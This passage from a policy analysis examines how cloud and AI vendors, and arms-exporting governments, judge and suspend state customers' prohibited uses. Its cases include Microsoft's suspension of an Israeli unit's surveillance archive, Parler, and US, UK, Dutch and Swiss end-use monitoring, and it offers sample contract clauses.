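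The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) suggests that the first review found nothing because "those who knew most told the least". Some engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence. Some of Microsoft's engineers in Israel had served in Unit 8200, and senior executives had to consider whether local staff had concealed information from the reviewers. Some of the silence may have been more innocent, because employees with Israeli security clearances might have been legally barred from telling headquarters what they knew. Microsoft has since said that it is reviewing how it manages clearances in certain countries.

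On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had cut off one of the ministry's units from some cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit.

### What evidence was enough

Microsoft relied on its own records in both reviews. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith lists financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and says the company never accessed the ministry's content. The evidence he describes concerned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

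Storage figures alone would have been weak evidence. Uncompressed telephone audio takes about 29 megabytes an hour, so 8,000 terabytes would hold roughly 280 million hours of it. Few lawful archives of phone calls are that large, but drone video or satellite images could fill the same space. Somebody had to tell Microsoft what was in the files. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting and said the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The emails may also have helped, since engineers who built a special storage area for a customer would probably have discussed its purpose, but Microsoft hasn't published any of them.

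Microsoft said it had found evidence that "supports elements of" The Guardian's reporting, which falls short of finding that the ministry broke a particular term. Anonymous sources told The Guardian that Microsoft had privately told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the terms. The difference between having supporting evidence and establishing a violation could matter in a lawsuit. Under the current Azure terms, Microsoft needs only a reasonable basis to limit an AI service, but the storage clause refers simply to "violations", so a court might ask whether one had occurred. The ministry's contract may have had different wording.

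According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company discussed the suspension with the ministry and invited it to provide further information showing that its use of the disabled services was consistent with the terms. So Microsoft didn't have to prove what the archive contained. Once its own records and the press reports agreed, the ministry had to explain its use of the services. This is a sensible way to handle a fact that only the customer knows, and it resembles what the courts wanted from the SAT company and BP, which was to consider the other side's evidence. Microsoft does not say whether the ministry provided any further information.

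### Where the recordings went

The suspension came 50 days after The Guardian's article, and by then the recordings were apparently gone. The Irish Examiner reports that Unit 8200 moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment.

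An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The claim is plausible because the unit had seven weeks to prepare, although an official in that position would be expected to make it. Microsoft declined to say what would prevent the military from moving the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Hossam Nasr, a campaigner and one of more than a dozen employees fired by Microsoft or arrested over protests, called the decision "unprecedented" but pointed out that most of Microsoft's contract with the military remained in force.

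The suspension still had some effect. The unit lost the AI services that Microsoft disabled and had to move a very large archive at short notice, and other customers learned that Microsoft would act. But the suspension came too late to stop the forbidden use. Only a much faster review could have been in time, because the archive was reportedly being moved before Microsoft hired Covington.

A vendor that runs the servers could write a freeze into the contract:

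> 1. If the Vendor receives credible information from any source, including the press, that the Ministry is using a function for a forbidden purpose, it may send the Ministry written questions. The Ministry must answer within 7 days.
> 2. Until the Vendor decides, the Ministry may read the material that the questions concern but may not delete it or move it to another provider.
> 3. If the Ministry does not answer, or the Vendor still reasonably believes that the use is forbidden, the Vendor may suspend the function.

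The second paragraph would have kept the recordings in the Netherlands while Covington worked, if Microsoft had sent its questions on the first day. An intelligence agency would hate it, because a newspaper article could get its archive frozen for a week. The agency would also have to trust that a foreign court wouldn't order the vendor to hand over the frozen data. I suspect few agencies would sign such a clause without a short time limit and a reviewer they chose.

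### The June 2026 summary and its critics

Covington's factual findings did not change after September 2025. The June summary lists five follow-up measures: closer human rights review before Microsoft signs national security contracts, a review of security clearances, periodic reviews of the policies as circumstances change, more guidance for employees, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The reporting channel most directly addresses what went wrong in the first review, if engineers did know about the recordings and nobody at headquarters heard about it.

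The month before, the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, had left after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that the investigation centered on whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance division reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily took over management of the office. The summary omits the investigation, the departures and the change in management.

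The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, signed a joint letter on 7 May with Access Now, Amnesty International, Fight for the Future and 7amleh asking Microsoft to publish its findings. EFF wanted the full scope of the findings, a list of the services Microsoft had suspended, and an account of the safeguards that now prevent a repeat. The June summary describes future safeguards in general terms but doesn't list the services, name the unit or reproduce Covington's report. Without the list, outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft stopped the whole surveillance programme or only part of it.

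Some secrecy is reasonable, because Microsoft owes its customers confidentiality and a full report could reveal military information. But Microsoft chose the investigators, controlled what they published and had its own conduct to defend. It could have let an outside body confirm that the suspended services matched the alleged programme, without publishing anything about the recordings.

### Parler, Nayara and Project Nimbus

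Amazon acted much faster against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account the next night. AWS had already flagged dozens of posts to Parler that encouraged violence. Parler sued in federal court in Seattle and argued, among other things, that it should have had 30 days to cure any breach.

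In *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January to order AWS to restore Parler's service. She found that the contract let AWS suspend or terminate immediately, and that Parler had not denied being in breach at the time. She also saw no public interest in making AWS host violent content. The ruling was preliminary, but Parler was offline until February, when it found another host. For a customer that depends on one vendor, losing the first hearing can matter more than winning the case two years later.

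AWS could find violations more easily than Microsoft could, because anyone could read Parler's posts. It didn't need a leak, and it could show the posts to a judge as evidence. The main dispute was whether Parler was removing the offending posts quickly enough.

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended the email and Teams accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nobody accused Nayara of misusing the software. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of EU law although neither Indian nor US law required the suspension. Reuters reported on 30 July that Microsoft had restored the services about eight days after suspending them and was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

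Whether or not Microsoft read the sanctions correctly, it judged a hard question of foreign law quickly, and any mistake affected a company that supplies fuel to much of India. The quick reversal also suggests that a customer with a lawsuit, and a government likely to take an interest, can get a review that a small firm probably wouldn't.

Israel appears to have avoided the problem through the terms it negotiated for Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon won in 2021. In October 2025 The Guardian, again with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the two companies had agreed not to suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if they found that its use broke their terms of service. According to an Israeli government analysis that the journalists described, the state may use the services for anything Israeli law permits, except infringing copyright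 or reselling the technology. If so, Israel had an any-lawful-use clause years before the Pentagon demanded one.

Google has said that the ministries on Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. That could be true even if Google has promised not to enforce the policy by suspending service. In that case, Google could judge that a ministry had broken the policy but couldn't suspend its service in response.

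If the report is right, the published suspension clauses don't reliably show what terms a large government has signed. AWS can suspend an ordinary customer on notice, but it may have no such right against Unit 8200, which reportedly planned to move the recordings to AWS. It isn't publicly known whether the unit moved them, or whether it would have done so under the Nimbus contract. The Decoder notes that Globes considered Microsoft more exposed than its rivals because it had never signed a dedicated contract with the Israeli government. Amazon and Google had also agreed to build data centres in Israel, which would keep the data away from foreign regulators.

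### How AI laboratories police ordinary accounts

The usual process for a small customer is quick and mostly automatic. When Google Cloud suspends a project, everything running in it shuts down, and the owner gets an email explaining how to appeal. In an emergency, Google may suspend a project without warning. Google has promised on its help pages that its staff will review an appeal within two business days. After nine months, it marks a suspended project for deletion.

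AI laboratories work in much the same way, except that they look at what users ask the model to do. Classifiers flag suspicious requests, employees review some of them, and the company warns the user or bans the account. Google's terms, for example, let the company log a customer's prompts once its automated tools detect possible abuse, to decide whether a violation occurred. Microsoft may also run classifiers on its AI services.

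On its transparency page, Anthropic reports totals of about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals for July to December 2025. About 3% of appeals succeeded, and Anthropic reversed roughly one ban in 850.

Most banned users never appealed, so we can't conclude that 849 bans in 850 were correct. Many of them were probably spammers who opened another account instead, but some innocent users may not have appealed either. The company that imposed the ban also decides the appeal. A random sample of bans, checked by someone outside the company, would be much better evidence of the error rate.

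AI labs can also catch governments this way if officials use ordinary accounts. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and others by comparing travel bookings with police records. The case was easy to judge because the user had typed the forbidden purpose into the prompt, OpenAI could read it, and the account can't have been worth much money.

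### Why a large or secret customer is harder to judge

None of that holds for the interior ministry. Its prompts might contain only audio files and an instruction to transcribe them. Its contract might forbid the vendor to read the prompts, and on a classified network the vendor might not see them at all. A classifier that works well on strangers who describe their plans would find very little in the ministry's prompts.

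A mistake can also do more harm when the customer is a ministry. When a vendor wrongly bans one of a million small accounts, it loses a subscription and the user loses some time. Wrongly suspending a ministry could interrupt an emergency line and expose the vendor to a claim for damages. A sensible vendor will therefore want better evidence before it acts against the ministry, even though the evidence available to it is worse.

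Revenue is also a problem, but the Microsoft case suggests that the total may matter less than who earns it. According to IHRB, the Guardian estimated that Microsoft sold Israeli intelligence units $10 million of engineering support during the war. That is a trivial amount for Microsoft, but it presumably mattered more to the managers in Israel whose job was to keep the ministry happy, and headquarters depended on those managers for information. A vendor that wants to judge its customers fairly should probably not rely on an account's sales team for the facts about that account.

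Enforcement can also lose the vendor future business. Globes reported that by May 2026 the ministry's defence IT units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wanted a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one ended. Some of this might have happened anyway because of Nimbus. In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) expects other states to avoid foreign vendors for national security work if such suspensions become common. A vendor that enforces its policy strictly may keep only the customers who were unlikely to break it.

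### Is the vendor a good enough judge?

Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford, makes a strong argument for letting vendors judge. A security agency that has just failed to prevent an attack, as Unit 8200 had in October 2023, is under pressure to collect more and is unlikely to restrain itself. Courts tend to defer to the executive in wartime. If neither will stop an abusive programme, the company hosting it may be the only party that can.

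The vendor also has practical advantages. It knows its own systems, so it can switch off one service, such as storage, and leave another, such as translation, running. It needs no court order and can act within a day when the evidence is public, as AWS did with Parler.

Microsoft's speed was of little use with Unit 8200, though, because the company first had to find out what had happened, and its privacy promise prevented it from looking at the files. I think the promise is good, and most customers would be worse off if Microsoft read their data whenever a newspaper made an allegation. But it means Microsoft can enforce its ban on mass surveillance only when someone else finds the surveillance. Unit 8200 had reportedly been storing calls for about three years before it was exposed, and a more careful agency might never have been.

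Dependence on leaks also makes enforcement uneven. Journalists investigate some governments more than others, and some governments are much better at preventing leaks or punishing leakers. Two ministries could run identical programmes on the same cloud, and the vendor would suspend only the one whose staff had talked to The Guardian. The suspended ministry would have a fair complaint about how the policy works, though that isn't a reason to leave its programme running.

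Berger also asks which products the vendor's restriction should cover. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance programme, and not just to hosting its recordings, it is unclear why an analyst in the programme may still use Word and Excel. Microsoft hasn't explained this publicly. A rule that covers storing, searching, transcribing and translating the intercepted calls, but not general office software, would be defensible, and a customer could at least predict how it would apply.

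Smith told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. That supports Microsoft's right to stop selling a service, but it doesn't make the company's account of the facts any more reliable. The federal government already has a say when American companies sell weapons abroad, and Berger suggests that US lawmakers could consider whether it should also have one in decisions like Microsoft's.

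## End-use monitoring of exported arms, where the seller's government judges

When an American company sells missiles abroad, the US government approves the sale, sets the conditions and sends officials to check on the buyer afterwards. The government, rather than the company, judges whether the buyer has misused the missiles. These checks are called *end-use monitoring*, and governments have decades of practice doing them with sovereign, secretive customers who dislike inspections. An AI vendor's government could in principle approve, set conditions on and monitor the interior ministry's use of a language model in the same way.

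### From the buyer's promise to a suspension

Foreign governments that receive US arms promise in writing to use them only for authorised purposes, to pass them on only with permission, and to keep them secure. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that these promises appear in the sale documents or in a standing agreement between the two governments. If neither limits the purpose, the Arms Export Control Act, the main US statute on arms sales, lists the permitted purposes, which include legitimate self-defence and internal security. An interior ministry would probably describe listening to its residents' calls as internal security.

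The checks after that depend on who made the sale. A company that sells directly to a foreign buyer needs an export licence from the State Department, which may run a *Blue Lantern* check on the deal before granting the licence, before shipment or after delivery. In the 2025 fiscal year the department began more than 390 of these checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the official report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. About 27% of the closed cases were unfavourable, compared with more than a third the year before, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

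When the US government is the seller, the Pentagon monitors the exported arms through a programme called *Golden Sentry*. Pentagon staff at US embassies make at least one routine check every quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. For sensitive items such as night vision devices and certain missiles, they inspect the storage site every year and check serial numbers against a list. According to *Chapter 8* of the manual of DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs the programme, the law requires Golden Sentry to give "reasonable assurance", as far as is practicable, that buyers are keeping their promises.

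If someone suspects a violation, the State Department investigates. It must tell Congress promptly if a substantial violation "may have occurred", and immediately if an unauthorised transfer has occurred. If either the President or Congress then determines that the buyer has substantially violated its promises, the buyer becomes ineligible for more arms. The President can keep sales going by certifying that a cut-off would seriously harm US security, unless Congress passes a joint resolution against the buyer. The buyer becomes eligible again once the President determines that the violation has stopped and accepts a new promise.

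A cut-off of this kind stops future deliveries, but the buyer can still use the missiles it already has, at least until they need spare parts.

### Whether the item is there, and how the buyer used it

The State Department's reasons for unfavourable Blue Lantern results in 2025 give a good idea of what the checks test.

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The foreign party refused to cooperate | 55 |
| The foreign party was unreliable, or officials had derogatory information about it | 29 |
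| Officials could not confirm that anyone had ordered or received the goods | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed | 9 |
| The storage was not secure | 5 |

These add up to 118, which is more than 27% of 350, so some cases presumably had more than one problem. "Derogatory information" might occasionally include misuse. The other reasons concern whether the buyer is real, has the goods and will talk to an inspector.

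Officials can close a case unfavourably without evidence that anyone diverted a weapon. In 2022 they closed 67 cases unfavourably and documented three unauthorised re-exports but no diversion, according to WTTL's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. The 27% also doesn't measure the share of all exports that is suspect, because officials choose cases partly by matching names against a watch list of about 295,000 entities.

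Golden Sentry, the Pentagon's monitoring programme, has the same gap. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon hadn't designed it to identify buyers who use weapons for unauthorised purposes. An inspector can see whether the seal on a missile container is unbroken. But if the container is empty and the buyer says it fired the missile, the inspector can't tell from the serial number what the missile hit.

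War makes it difficult even to count exported weapons. Since 2022 the Pentagon has let buyers in hostile environments count their own weapons and report the result. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* reports that the Pentagon had no common baseline of the items it was supposed to be monitoring there.

The war in Yemen is the best-documented case of a seller's government failing to check how buyers used their weapons. Between 2015 and 2021, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates received at least $54.6 billion in military support through the Pentagon, most of it arms and training that they had paid for. Several reports found that their airstrikes had caused extensive civilian harm. Yet GAO's *Yemen* (2022) found that the Pentagon had not reported any incidents of possible unauthorised use, and that the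 State Department could not produce evidence that it had investigated any. Pentagon policy required officials to report any sign that a buyer had used US weapons against anything except legitimate military targets, but the officials said they lacked guidance on how to do this.

The officials also told the auditors that a use which harms civilians "would not necessarily constitute 'misuse'", a statement that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes critically. They were right about the law, because an attack on a military target can kill civilians and still be lawful if the attacker took precautions and did not expect excessive harm. Judging whether an attack was lawful therefore requires finding out what the attacker knew and expected, which can't be done by counting missiles, as the monitoring programme does.

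The State Department responded in August 2023 with a procedure for reported civilian harm. Officials first establish whether a US weapon was involved, then assess whether the buyer broke its promises, and decide on a response. The Pentagon has been slower. It finished a study of Golden Sentry's scope in 2025, but in early 2026 it was still reviewing its guidance, and GAO still listed its own recommendation as open. Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that in February 2026 President Trump ordered an examination of the rules for enhanced monitoring as part of a drive to sell more arms. The examination seems unlikely to lead to closer attention to how buyers use weapons.

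### What officials did with 158 incidents

A tip-off about misuse matters only if an official follows it up. By February 2025 the Pentagon's tracker listed 158 incidents in which a buyer may have broken its promises. Embassy staff had noticed many of them, twelve came from news reports or social media, and buyers had reported fifteen themselves. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. In one, the buyer had not secured its equipment properly, and in the other two, a hostile armed group was driving US-supplied vehicles. None involved a buyer using a weapon for a forbidden purpose.

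Most of the other incidents may have been trivial, but nobody can show that they were. Of the 105 closed cases in the tracker, 73 had no clear finding on whether a violation had occurred. One concerned an anti-tank missile that had reached an adversary, and the responsible official told GAO that he had never investigated it. Another official did not remember a report that a military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation, although the case had been open for five years.

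The auditors also found that although Congress wants to hear about substantial violations that may have occurred, officials typically waited to report one until they had confirmed it. Investigations had no deadline, so cases that nobody could confirm stayed open. A vendor that may suspend service when it "reasonably believes" a trigger has fired could also start waiting for confirmation, especially if the staff handling the case would prefer not to upset the customer.

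In one case, the Pentagon agency that runs Golden Sentry reported that a buyer might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided that this was not a violation, because the sale document had not clearly defined how the buyer could use the aircraft. It then told the embassy to get the requirements clarified.

### Three American tests of unlawful use

US officials can stop military supplies under several rules that ask quite different questions.

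| Rule | What officials have to decide | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Export Control Act | Did the country substantially violate the agreed terms, in quantity or in gravity? | Further sales and deliveries to the country |
| Leahy laws | Is there credible information that a unit of the security forces committed a gross violation of human rights? | US assistance to that unit |
| National Security Memorandum 20 (2024–25) | Are the country's written assurances "credible and reliable"? | Supplies, if the country gives no assurances; otherwise whatever officials consider appropriate |

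The *Leahy laws* are two statutes, one for the State Department and one for the Pentagon, named after Senator Patrick Leahy. Gross violations include torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape. The laws are easier to apply than a general embargo because "credible information" is a much lower standard than proof, and because the penalty applies to one battalion or police squad instead of a whole country, just as revoking the ministry's transcription key is easier than cancelling its contract.

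But the Leahy laws cover assistance that the United States provides, and generally don't reach weapons that a country buys with its own money, which excludes most of what Saudi Arabia bought. A government can also restore a unit's eligibility by taking steps to bring the people responsible to justice. In 2024 the State Department found that five Israeli units had committed gross violations before the Gaza war. It accepted that four had dealt with the matter, cleared the fifth that August, and cut off none of them. (Mass surveillance isn't on the list of gross violations, so a unit that only listened to phone calls would have nothing to worry about.)

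*National Security Memorandum 20*, which President Biden signed in February 2024, required countries receiving US arms to promise in writing that they would follow international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and would not arbitrarily block US-backed humanitarian aid. The State and Defense departments then had to report to Congress on whether the promises were credible. Their May 2024 report covered seven countries in armed conflict. The departments found it "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used US weapons in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law or with good practice for protecting civilians, but said Israel had not shared enough information for them to verify particular cases. They accepted Israel's assurances as credible and reliable, so deliveries could continue.

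The two conclusions can both be true, because a country can sincerely promise to obey the law, and have working courts and investigators, while some of its soldiers break it. But the memorandum let officials judge whether the buyer was sincere instead of the harder question of how it behaved. If the ministry's contract required the vendor's government to judge only whether the ministry's assurances were credible, a letter from the minister might be enough.

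The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025, which it could do without a vote in Congress because the memorandum was a presidential policy. The statutes remain in force, but buyers no longer have to give the extra assurances, and nobody has to report on whether such assurances are credible.

### Britain suspends some licences and exempts the F-35

The British government's licensing criteria require ministers to predict how exported items will be used, and to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that someone might use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian law. On 2 September 2024 ministers applied this test to Israel and suspended about 30 licences. They exempted parts for the F-35, a fighter that Britain builds with the United States and other partners, unless the parts were identifiably going to Israel. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human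 rights organisation, challenged the exemption in court.

The litigation revealed that officials judging Israel's conduct had examined 413 incidents in Gaza and found one possible breach, according to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*. The possible breach was the attack on World Central Kitchen that killed seven foreign aid workers. Officials had not cleared the rest, and at a hearing recorded in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Arms exports to Israel* (2025), an MP said that they had lacked the information to decide 411 of the 413. Hamish Falconer, the minister for the Middle East, agreed with the general point, explaining that armies often choose targets using intelligence that other states never see and that an attacker's intent is hard to judge from outside.

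Britain might not have suspended any arms exports if the test had required a proven violation. Ministers could act because they only had to judge the risk, which they could do with evidence that was easier to get. Falconer said that questions about aid and detainees "require less insight into the minds of those making decisions". In June 2024 officials still considered Israel committed to humanitarian law, but in July they changed their minds, mainly because of its treatment of detainees and the war's effect on civilians, including damage to water and sanitation. The Foreign Secretary told his colleague that a clear risk was "the only conclusion available to him", according to the High Court's judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025).

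Al-Haq argues that the incident-by-incident method was badly flawed because it missed overall patterns. Israel had said it carried out 10,000 strikes in the first two months, so 413 incidents over eleven months were a small sample, and officials could reach no view on nearly all of those incidents. The criticism is persuasive about the conduct of hostilities but less damaging to the suspension itself, since ministers eventually found a clear risk without resolving the incidents. The method may have delayed the suspension, though, which came nearly eleven months after the review began.

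The court didn't have to decide whether the F-35 exception would contribute to war crimes. The Defence Secretary had advised that Britain couldn't withhold parts from Israel alone, because they go into a shared pool of spares, and that a general suspension would seriously weaken NATO. On 30 June 2025 Males and Steyn refused Al-Haq permission to bring the case. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Parliament has not made the treaties that Al-Haq relied on, such as the Arms Trade Treaty, part of British law. A British court can normally interpret such a treaty only if it needs to do so to settle a question of British law.
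2. The licensing criteria mention Britain's treaty obligations, but the minister had openly departed from the criteria for the F-35. The court therefore couldn't review whether he had applied them correctly.
3. Defence and foreign relations are matters for ministers, who answer to Parliament and ultimately to voters. The court should be very slow to overrule them.

The second step should worry anyone drafting a shutdown clause. The government left its test in place, agreed that it had been met, and then announced an exception, as the criteria allowed. A contract that lets the vendor's government waive the trigger "in exceptional cases" would have the same weakness.

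In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025 (Dingemans, 2025). GLAN's lawyers, who supported Al-Haq, see an "accountability gap". In *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, they point out that the court never found the exception compatible with humanitarian law, only that British judges couldn't decide whether it was. MPs have tried to ask the question instead. They received a delayed letter, and a minister told them that the F-35 was "a matter for the MOD".

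The test has continued to work for other equipment. By September 2026 the government had suspended or refused more than 80 licences for items that the Israeli military could use in Gaza (Prinsley, 2026, *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel*). F-35 parts remained largely exempt (Eichner, 2026, *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens*). Campaign Against Arms Trade argues in *Dead Letter* (2026), drawing on the wars in Yemen and Gaza, that the whole system favours conclusions ministers have already reached. The refusals are some evidence against that, but ministers exempted the F-35, the export that mattered most to Britain's own defence.

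### The Dutch courts set a question and a deadline

Dutch exports of F-35 parts to Israel stopped in February 2024, after three organisations won a case against the government in the court of appeal. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, which overturned the ban, although its adviser, the Procurator General, had recommended rejecting the appeal (Opinio Juris, *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, 2025). In its ruling of 3 October, the Dutch Supreme Court (2025) gave the minister six weeks to reassess whether the export licence created a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law.

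The Dutch judges also left the judgement to a minister. Scholars writing in Verfassungsblog (2025) approve, because the government is accountable to parliament, and think a court should ask only whether the minister could reasonably have reached the decision. According to their summary, the treaty and the EU rules on arms exports don't oblige a state to reassess an old licence when new information appears, but a state that does reassess has to use the criteria in those rules. The British minister could set his criteria aside by announcing an exception to Parliament, whereas the Dutch minister had to answer the question.

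The answer was that it was too early to say. After the ceasefire of 10 October, ministers thought they couldn't yet judge whether F-35 parts might contribute to violations, and they withheld the parts for six months, as The Brussels Times' *Netherlands puts sale of F-35 parts to Israel on hold* reports. No Dutch parts have gone directly to Israel since 12 February 2024, according to PAX's *Crucial victory*, by one of the organisations that sued. (Parts can presumably still reach Israel inside aircraft and spares that other countries supply.)

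Both governments were uncertain about what Israel would do with the parts, but they chose opposite defaults. Dutch supply remained suspended until ministers could be confident, while Britain kept supplying the shared pool because ministers feared the consequences of stopping. Law can't fully explain the difference. Britain had more to lose by stopping, because it makes critical F-35 components that no other country supplies.

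### Switzerland gets access before it ships

British officials have little chance of finding out what happened to a licensed item. In July 2025, 84 of the 347 open licences for Israel covered goods that Israel was supposed to send on to other countries. When an MP asked what proof Israel had to give that the goods had left Israel, Rosemary Pratt, the official in charge of export controls, replied that once an item leaves the UK, "the UK does not have control over it". The trade minister, Chris Bryant, added that the government's relationship is with the exporter, and that officials do the work before they issue the licence.

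Since 2012, Switzerland has been able to require the buyer's government to sign a declaration, before delivery, that it won't pass the weapons on and that Swiss officials may inspect them. The Swiss introduced these inspections, called *post-shipment verifications*, after hand grenades they had sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria. Swiss officials and embassy staff visit the buyer, ask to see the weapons and compare the serial numbers with the delivery papers.

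Swiss inspectors usually make fewer than a dozen visits a year, and on most of them they find everything in place. In Lebanon, however, they could find only nine of the 40 small arms that Switzerland had delivered in 2016. Switzerland made the result public in 2019 and stopped approving arms exports to Lebanon until further notice.

The advantage of this design is that the buyer agrees to inspections before delivery. A buyer that wants the weapons will sign nearly anything reasonable, and if it refuses, the seller can take that into account before supplying them. After delivery, the seller would have to rely on the buyer's goodwill. The inspectors still can't force open an armoury, but the Swiss don't need to prove what happened to the 31 missing weapons to stop supplying more. Like their American counterparts, however, Swiss inspectors mainly establish where a weapon is, and a rifle found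 in its proper place may have been misused the week before.

### What an AI contract could borrow

Advance consent would suit the interior ministry's contract because the ministry is most willing to accept inspections just before it signs. It would also help if the vendor's government had to publish how many inspections it made and how many found problems. The State Department reported three violations and left dozens of cases without a finding, which outsiders know only because Congress asked its auditors to look. With published counts, anyone could see that a year had passed without inspections, and the ministry's recordings could stay secret.

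The clear-risk test is probably the most useful thing to copy. An inspector who had to prove that a given recording came from a regional telephone exchange might end up in the same position as the British officials with their 411 incidents. To find a clear risk, the inspector could rely on facts that are easier to establish, such as a jump in transcription, a missing authorisation, or a ministry's earlier lies about a similar programme.

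The contract can't bind the vendor's government, which isn't a party to it. The terms would have to go into an agreement between the two governments or into an export licence, and might read:

> 1. The Ministry agrees to let inspectors from the Vendor's government examine its use of the service up to four times a year, on 14 days' notice. The inspectors choose which records to see.
> 2. The Vendor's government publishes each year the number of inspections and how many were favourable, unfavourable or inconclusive. It does not publish the records.
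> 3. If the Vendor's government finds a clear risk that the Ministry is using a function for a forbidden purpose, the Vendor must suspend the function. The government need not decide whether any single use was forbidden.
> 4. If the Vendor's government has not decided within 30 days of an inspection, the Vendor must suspend the function until it decides.

The third paragraph creates a duty that somebody other than the ministry can enforce, which a two-party contract can't do. The fourth uses the Dutch default and should stop cases from staying open for five years. That default is harsh on an innocent ministry whose inspectors are slow, and the emergency line would need an exemption. The drafter would also have to specify what happens if the ministry won't open its logs.

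Much of arms monitoring doesn't carry over to AI models. A rifle can sit in an armoury for twenty years, and an inspector can count it on each annual visit. A query to the model is over in seconds and leaves only a log, if anyone kept one. The inspector might read 10,000 log entries without learning whose voices were transcribed. The ministry could also run a leaked or copied model on a hundred machines, with nothing like a weapon's serial number to tell the copies apart. Annual visits are also too slow for a programme that can transcribe a city's phone calls in a month.

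In other ways the AI vendor has advantages over the missile seller. A hosted model can record each request as it arrives, including the instructions that came with it, while a missile holds no record of why it was fired. The vendor can also switch off a service that it runs, whereas the State Department can only withhold the next shipment. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, after which Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide, showed that a government can get an AI service stopped far from its own territory almost at once, though the order did not concern misuse by a customer. For models on the vendor's cloud, a government could in principle learn more about use through inspection than it does through Golden Sentry, and could act on it sooner. A copy on the ministry's own machines presents a problem much closer to the missile seller's.

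### The seller state's interests

A government's reasons for selling arms still apply when it judges the buyer. US transfers reached a record $117.9 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. GAO examined incidents involving twelve buyers and found that US officials approved at least $46 billion in new sales to them while the incidents were under investigation. The embassy staff who inspect weapons also manage the sales programme and relations with the buyer's armed forces. A Pentagon official told the auditors that staff might not report badly secured night vision devices, for fear of disrupting the relationship. Microsoft had a similar problem with its Israeli subsidiary, where the people who knew the customer best had reasons to keep it happy.

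With AI surveillance, the seller's government might have a further reason to overlook misuse, because it might want the intelligence the surveillance produces. If the ministry shares intelligence with that government, a programme that records every call in a border region could be as useful to the inspectors' colleagues as to the ministry.

The usual reply is that only a state can put real pressure on another state, and there is much truth in it. The ministry can ignore a letter from a software company, and if the company suspends the service, the ministry can move its recordings to a competitor, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do. A government can block that move by forbidding all its vendors to supply the programme. It can also withhold things that no vendor controls, such as aid, spare parts or a trade agreement. After one of the unauthorised transfers, the State Department paused security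 assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars planned for it.

However, even a state may not have enough influence. British ministers considered asking the other F-35 partners to stop supplying Israel but concluded that they had no realistic chance of persuading them. A government would have similarly little influence if the ministry could rent an equally good model from a vendor in another country.

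The reply also shows only that a state should apply the pressure, not that the same officials should decide whether the ministry broke its promise. The American record is a fairly good argument for giving that decision to people who don't manage the sales. None of this helps when the customer is the vendor's own government. If the Pentagon buys a model from an American company, the officials who would enforce an export condition against a foreign ministry work for the customer.

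## Spyware contracts, where the customer can refuse inspection

Intelligence agencies already buy software on terms much like the interior ministry's. *Spyware* secretly takes over a phone and copies what is on it. A private company sells it to a state agency under a contract that forbids certain targets, and the agency keeps the records of whom it spied on. If a journalist's phone turns out to be infected, the vendor has to ask the agency suspected of infecting it for the evidence.

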